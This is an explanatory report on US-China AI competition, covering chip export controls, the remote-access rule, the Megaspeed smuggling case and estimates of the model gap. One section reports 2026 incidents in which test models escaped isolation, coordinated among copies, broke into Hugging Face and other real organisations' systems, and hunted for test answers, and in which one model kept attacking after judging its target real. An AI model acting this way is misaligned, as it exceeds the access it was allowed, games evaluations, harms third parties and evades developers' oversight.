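# Managing AI competition between the United States and China: a joint safety agreement or containment

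## The choice between a deal and holding China back

The United States and China make the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and each government must decide how to respond to the other's. In American debate, the choice is usually between two policies. Containment means slowing China's AI development by denying the country chips, chipmaking tools, rented computing power and access to American models. A joint safety agreement is any commitment by the two countries, alone or with others, that restricts how both of them develop, test, release or use advanced AI. The United States can pursue containment without China's consent, but it can't make an agreement without it. An agreement also has a domestic drawback, because American companies would face the same limits as Chinese ones.

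### What the policies act on

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Developers train these models by running very large calculations on specialised chips in data centres, and they need more chips to serve the models to customers. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, calls this computing power, or compute, the most critical input into AI development. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, and wrote the essay shortly before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Compute is also the input that a government can most easily withhold, because chips have to be manufactured and shipped.

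The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips through export controls, which forbid sending a listed technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. For years, a Chinese company could get round these controls by renting time on chips in another country. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if the data centre using them provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

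None of this affects open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that other people can run and alter the models on their own machines. Almost all of China's models are open, as Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Users can change such a model without its developer knowing, so the original safeguards are hard to keep in place, and nobody can recall a model once it is released.

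In arms control, rival states agree to limit weapons or how they test and use them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. When keeping such an agreement means giving something up, each side wants verification, a way to check that the other is complying. Whether verification could work for AI is one of the main disputes in this field. McGuire asserts that an AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify, but gives no technical argument for this claim.

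*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, describes the United States and China as the world's leading AI powers. Other countries build AI too, but a deal that left out either of these two would leave a leading developer unrestricted. McGuire puts Chinese models only about eight months behind American ones, yet expects China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese developers make up some of the difference with American chips that they buy, smuggle or rent. They also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

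### A rival's power and a shared accident

People in this debate often have different dangers of AI in mind, so they talk past one another.

One danger is what a rival government could do with strong AI. McGuire warns that China's use of AI in cyberattacks, military operations and intelligence work may soon be the largest national security threat to the United States and its allies. The danger is also commercial, since companies from both countries are competing for the same world market. A wider American lead reduces the danger to Americans and increases it for the Chinese. McGuire's strategy relies on this, arguing that Chinese leaders would become willing to bargain if they saw American AI as a profound threat.

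The other danger affects everyone, whoever builds the system. A non-state group could use a model to help make a biological weapon, and the disease would spread beyond the country where the group released it. Developers could also lose control of their own systems, meaning that the systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Being ahead does not in itself protect a country, because the system that fails may be its own. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Chinese Communist Party shares this view, and that the party fears an American laboratory rushing out a model under investor pressure more than it fears Chinese laboratories, which it believes it controls. This is an inference, though a plausible one.

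Two American companies gave concrete examples in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its staff were measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble. Many copies of it were running at once, each supposed to work alone and offline. They got onto the internet, left one another messages, divided up the work and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93 percent came from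 a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The timing is perhaps more worrying. The first improvised message dates from 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of the conduct in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening, and testing resumed. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and its investigators made the connection the next day.

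Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic and an outside testing firm had misunderstood each other, and the test machines had a live internet connection although Claude's instructions described a simulation without one. Of the three models involved, the only internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but the older Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion and continued the attack. Anthropic classes the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developers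 intend). The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

None of this came near a catastrophe. The OpenAI models obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But the incidents show that current models can take harmful actions that, in OpenAI's words, "no human directed", and that the developer may not learn of them until weeks later. This risk is not limited to American laboratories. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and a developer's staff do not monitor models that other people run on their own computers.

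The same incidents also show why the two dangers are easy to confuse. A model that can break into other people's networks could cause an accident in a poorly isolated test, and it is also useful to an intelligence service. A limit on such models would reduce the risk of accidents for both countries and take a weapon away from each.

### How the ranking drives the policy

Someone who worries most about the Chinese government will want the United States as far ahead as possible and will be suspicious of any limit on American companies. Those more worried about losing control of AI will care more about how fast everyone is developing it. The Center for American Progress takes the second view. It argues that the work of controlling AI needs more time, and that competition between the two countries reduces the time available. It thinks fear of a rogue system would be enough to get both governments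 to negotiate, even if they don't trust each other.

The disagreement is about more than which danger is worst. McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and that this will eventually require cooperation, but thinks the Chinese government mainly fears falling further behind and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. Someone could consider loss of control the worst danger and still favour containment, because they think China would not keep an agreement or that a long lead would give American developers time to be careful.

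Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which quotes the remark, points out that this argument rests on a prediction about what China will do. If the prediction were wrong, the conclusion might change, though the think tank concedes that the American position might stay the same.

Chinese state media drew a similar distinction. Ahead of the talks planned for September, a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television called for separating a "genuine security threat" from what is "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress considers this the right place for negotiators to begin. The distinction also suits Beijing, since Chinese officials already describe the chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back and could use it to argue that the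 controls are a matter of competition, not security.

### The range of options

Between doing nothing and stopping together there are several positions, and most serious proposals sit somewhere in the middle.

1. Unrestricted competition: companies in both countries build and sell what they like, chips included.
2. Containment alone: the United States keeps or tightens its controls and does not negotiate over AI.
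3. Containment with narrow talks: the controls stay, and officials meet to discuss a short list of shared risks.
4. Limited agreements: both governments make particular promises, such as an emergency channel or a restriction on one military use, and otherwise go on competing.
5. A verified joint slowdown or pause: both countries hold back the development of frontier AI, and each can check on the other.

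Neither government allows unrestricted competition. The United States licenses chip sales, and according to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration had also built what amounted to a secret licensing system for American frontier models by September 2026.

In an essay, McGuire considers a version of containment alone, in which the United States keeps its present controls and waits for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten China into cooperating. McGuire rejects this approach because it makes American security depend on a disaster bad enough to change minds in Beijing. It would also leave the two governments with no agreed way to warn each other if a model escaped human control in the meantime.

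Proposals that combine containment with narrow talks have quite different aims. McGuire wants "maximum pressure", which means closing every loophole in the chip rules and extending the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Meanwhile, the two countries would talk only about safety, to prepare for a real agreement later, when China was weaker. MacCarthy and Schonander ask for much less. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its conduct depend on the other's. They too would keep export controls off the agenda, but they object to using safety talks as another way to limit what Chinese models can do.

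Chips can come up in talks even when they are left off the agenda. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who, McGuire recalls, complained about the chip controls.

Limited agreements would go a step further. The Center for American Progress proposed measures including an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and a shared commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control. It argues that keeping such research secret gives no lasting advantage, while a rival's badly controlled model endangers everybody. The two governments might make these promises because they would give up little by doing so, but for the same reason the promises would not slow either side down.

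More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 urging the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to build their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which did not specify how to do this. Anthropic has since called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to the Center for American Progress. So far the companies have slowed only their own work, and only briefly. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July disclosures, becoming the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Both companies also held back some releases, but neither was stopping, Axios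 noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A joint slowdown would also include Chinese developers, last longer and be verified.

Narrow talks and limited agreements both leave the export controls in place, so a government that chooses either is pursuing containment and cooperation at once. Even a joint slowdown would not have to end the controls. American policy combined the two in November 2026. The rule on rented compute took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. At those talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

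In early December 2026, the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, as Bessent confirmed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Huizhong Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had since agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but by late November neither side had explained how that would work, according to Efosa Udinmwen in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two governments had announced no limit on how either country trains or releases frontier models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20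 summit in Miami.

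## How the United States restricts China's access to AI computing power

Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes them with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Other companies build the chips into servers and install them in data centres, and the customers who rent them may be on another continent. American law can now restrict each of these steps, although it barely covered rental until November 2026.

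Under the foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software, which include nearly all advanced chips. A company shipping chips from Taiwan to Malaysia may therefore need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

### Tools and factories

The bureau issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. It tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The restrictions on equipment matter as much as those on chips. Without them, a ban on Nvidia's products would protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, and they could still buy the machines they need to supply the market.

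In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls on China to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory. This fast memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip and supplies it with data, so a Chinese company that makes a good processor still needs the memory.

A Chinese company could also design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. To prevent this, a January 2025 rule requires factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the presumption applies to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, a level of miniaturisation several generations behind the most advanced. Factories had three ways to show that a chip was harmless. The November 2026 rule narrowed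 them, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

### What Nvidia may sell to China

Policy on finished chips has been less steady. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026. It also loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

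Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials now consider license applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, both qualify. For anything faster, officials still start from a presumption of denial. That rules out Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. In May 2026, the news site Domino Theory noted that Washington had not agreed to loosen the controls on the B30A, a Blackwell chip.

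To get the more lenient review, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not wait longer for their own orders, and the exports must not use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States.
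- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Because of the testing condition, chips made in Taiwan travel to the United States before they go to China. They incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

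The easier terms apply only to chips exported from the United States to a user in China. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a subsidiary in, say, Singapore still faces the presumption of denial. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed in guidance on 31 May that a licence requirement dating from 2023 applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are. The arrangement is odd, since American officials could inspect the chips more easily in Singapore than in Shanghai.

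On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures, which are normally secret. According to its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), exporters asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and Commerce approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all of which the Pentagon lists as having alleged links to the Chinese military, account for 31 percent of the approved chips. McGuire called the share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had carried out a serious security review.

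McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", but the committee's figures are for chips permitted for export, and far fewer seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips for China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason.

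The Chinese government has also restricted imports of the H200, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne also reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since the $2.4 billion would work out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the market price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales or the count is too high. In any case, American law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the United States could no longer stop any chips stored there by refusing an export licence.

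### Chips that never enter China

For most of this period, Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a legal opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. The bureau concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, because no hardware or software changed hands. This reasoning made sense for ordinary cloud computing, but it also let a company in Beijing legally train an AI model on chips in Malaysia that it was barred from importing.

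The rule that the Commerce Department made public on 16 November 2026 reverses this for large users. It took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gave the start date as 16 November, which conflicts with the rule's text.

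Its main provision requires a licence for chips that supply a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies, in data centres "wherever located". The requirement applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips abroad knowing of that use. It also covers customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is registered elsewhere.

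"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 TPP each, or somewhat more H200s, which fall below the ceiling. The threshold is low compared with what Chinese companies want, as the licences for Tencent alone covered 150,000 chips. An operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several sites because, as Morrison Foerster explains, data centres count as one if a network lets them share work and data as a single system.

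The rule also covers changes of use. For example, a data centre that buys chips for European customers needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials will decide these applications case by case, so the rule permits some large rentals to continue.

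Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must also find out who their customers are, including who owns them indirectly. This may be the hardest part to carry out, because a chip exporter has to learn about its customer's customers, and a data centre may have to trace ownership through several resellers and holding companies to find a Chinese parent company.

U.S. chip rules exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, because the Commerce Department considers them less of a security threat. But operators could later use the same chips to train language models. To qualify for the exemption, they must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so the exemption is sound only if their reports are accurate.

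A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Commerce judged that chips sent to these five countries were unusually likely to end up somewhere else. There is an exception for companies with an American parent if the exporter reports the shipments, which favours American cloud companies over local ones. Governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and a lower standing under American export law.

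EconoTimes reports that on 20 November President Trump said his administration was stopping companies from putting data centres in other countries, arguing that China would take them all, and promised "tremendous penalties" for any that did so. The published rule contains no such ban. Trump gave no details and admitted that he had not briefed the officials responsible.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

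Buying chips outside China and secretly moving them there was illegal long before November 2026. In the simplest method, a company whose name raises no suspicion orders servers for a data centre in Southeast Asia, declares that they will stay there, and then sends them on to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleges that some of Nvidia's own licence applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that Chinese universities on an American blacklist have also obtained Nvidia chips.

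Megaspeed International, a Singapore company founded by the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang, rents out computing power. It is suspected of using this method while also serving Chinese customers remotely. The company grew out of an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business and within three years was one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip to* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation in 2023, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

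Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies was legal at the time, but a crime may have occurred if some of the hardware left Malaysia. Singapore's government has investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere. Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported. In late November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Selling these chips to China requires a licence, which officials refuse by default.

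Estimates of the flow of banned chips to China vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* says that 240,000 banned chips, most of them H100s and H200s, reached China with Huang's help. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia but says only that some of those chips may have gone to China. These figures come from press reports on an open investigation and remain allegations. If the first figure is even roughly right, a single network carried more restricted chips into China than Nvidia's licensed sales did in the quarter to October.

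The cases that have reached prosecutors are much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes as charges brought* describes charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so these would contain about 7,300 chips. Public evidence does not show whether the 240,000 figure is exaggerated or prosecutors have found only a little of the traffic.

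### How well the government enforces its rules

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Huang. The agents needed Singapore's help to enter the company because they have no police powers abroad. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Tang reports that seventeen months later, the two departments were still promising to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

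Part of the delay may have been political. Bessent said in November that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the November rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

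Democrats on two House committees have since asked Lutnick whether anyone halted the inquiry and gave him until 1 December to answer. The Justice Department's statement did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing, according to EconoTimes. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang.

If Trump's explanation is correct, more inspectors would not have solved the problem. An administration that wants a trade truce has a reason not to act on a large violation, and Chinese officials can see that.

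Several bills in Congress would leave the executive branch less discretion. The House has passed one by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would write control over remote access into law. A later administration could then not drop it by changing a regulation. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips and having the Commerce Department track where the chips go. Bills not enacted by early January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse.

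Export controls are also poorly suited to the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, because a chip that a subsidiary buys and uses in Texas has not been exported. In a letter of 12 November, senators asked the Commerce Department to address this gap.

### Allies and Chinese retaliation

The controls on chipmaking tools depend especially on two allies, the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment. Both governments have restricted some sales to China, but not always as strictly as Washington wants. One of the Senate bills would compel them to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

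The Trump administration has also tried a more cooperative approach. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. The declaration they signed does not oblige them to copy American export controls. The arrangement is loose enough that, less than a year after joining, Singapore was on the Commerce Department's list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

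China's strongest response has been to restrict exports of materials that other countries need. In December 2024, a day after the United States extended its controls on chipmaking tools, China banned exports to America of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. Rare earths give China more leverage. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and factory machinery. In October 2025 its Commerce Ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. This requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rules.

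After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, China suspended its October measures for a year, though it kept older controls on seven rare earths. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Without that rule, a blacklisted company can buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Certain* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it.

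So China had already shown that it could get an American export control lifted, at least for a time, when the U.S. Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule a week after that date. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

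## How far the restrictions have slowed China

The export controls restrict chips, so they affect China's models only by limiting the chips that developers can get. China is far behind in making chips, but its models are only months behind, and people disagree about how many months.

### Chip output

The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its most powerful, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4 percent of Nvidia's total, or 6 percent at the top of the range of uncertainty.

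McGuire's figure of about 2 percent compares China with all American firms. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, which may explain the lower number, though McGuire doesn't show the calculation. The Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where McGuire is a fellow, has published a similar estimate and stated its assumptions. It estimates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's output is growing much faster.

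These estimates cover chips made in China, but Chinese companies also use foreign ones. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory. If most of the 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for China were H200s, delivering them all would have given China about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

Huawei's output depends on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the American restrictions of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while half use a slower kind. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around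 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. It calculates that Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die is only the processor, without the memory. Both estimates could be right, in which case China's output depends on how fast its memory makers expand.

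Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI cards shipped in China in 2025, or 1.65 million out of about 4 million, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. IDC's figure covers only the Chinese market and counts slow and fast cards equally, so it doesn't contradict the much lower estimates of 2 to 4 percent.

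### Estimates of the gap between models

Researchers usually measure how far behind a Chinese model is by finding when an American model first performed as well. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office that tests models, examined a leading Chinese model in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI assigned each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted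 all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a lag of only about two months, and CAISI also found near-parity on several well-known public tests, including a set of competition mathematics problems on which DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. But on CAISI's own private programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek 44.

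CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the export controls, so it may not be fully independent. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek itself partly agrees with its assessment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's technical paper says that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

Public tests tend to make developers who are behind look stronger than they are, because the questions can leak into training data and developers can practise for the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

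In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index reported a much smaller gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global (2026) described as near parity. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the September talks, lists the scores behind that figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on Chatbot Arena and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 had 1,464. Chatbot Arena's users compare two anonymous answers and pick the one they prefer, and the site converts their votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess.

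In an Elo system, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A lead of 39 points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 percent. The 2.7 percent figure is 39 divided by 1,464, which depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink it to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. The near-even win rate is real, but it mostly shows that people asking ordinary questions like both models' answers about equally. Many of those questions are too easy to show a difference between two strong models.

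In October the state-run newspaper China Daily reported a gap of "around 3 percent, the lowest on record" (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Stanford's April figure was slightly lower, so the newspaper was either rounding or using another measure.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this powerful until early 2027 (Fortune, 2026). American officials and executives had been relying on estimates that the US led by six to twelve months (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Some analysts now thought the gap could shrink to "weeks" (Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute,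 a think tank.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the Chinese model K3 behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a week older. The Decoder reported that K3 was also the first Chinese model to take first place in a ranking of web pages by human preference.

The harder tests gave a different result. The Decoder also reported scores on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems. British and American government testers examined K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

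| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Web page design, rated by human preference | 1,679 points | 1,631 points |
| Multi-step professional tasks, rated by Artificial Analysis | 1,668 points | 1,760 points |
| FrontierMath, hardest level | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average steps completed out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws exploited to the point of running any code the attacker likes, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

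The testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the results compare what the models can do, and an ordinary customer would get less help from the American ones. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers could run only a small selection of tests on it. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best American models did so in six and seven.

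The estimated gap between Chinese and US models varies by a factor of about three depending on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 applied the same method to two indexes. The Chinese model K3 was about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's, although its Epoch AI score was preliminary. K3 does best on tasks for AI agents and short programming problems, which make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index takes account of how hard each test is.

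The larger estimate is more convincing as a measure of general ability, since it agrees better with the mathematics and hacking results. It is still a smaller gap than the eight months CAISI had found for DeepSeek in the spring. The trend in hacking points the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Shortly before K3's weights came out, it put the lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

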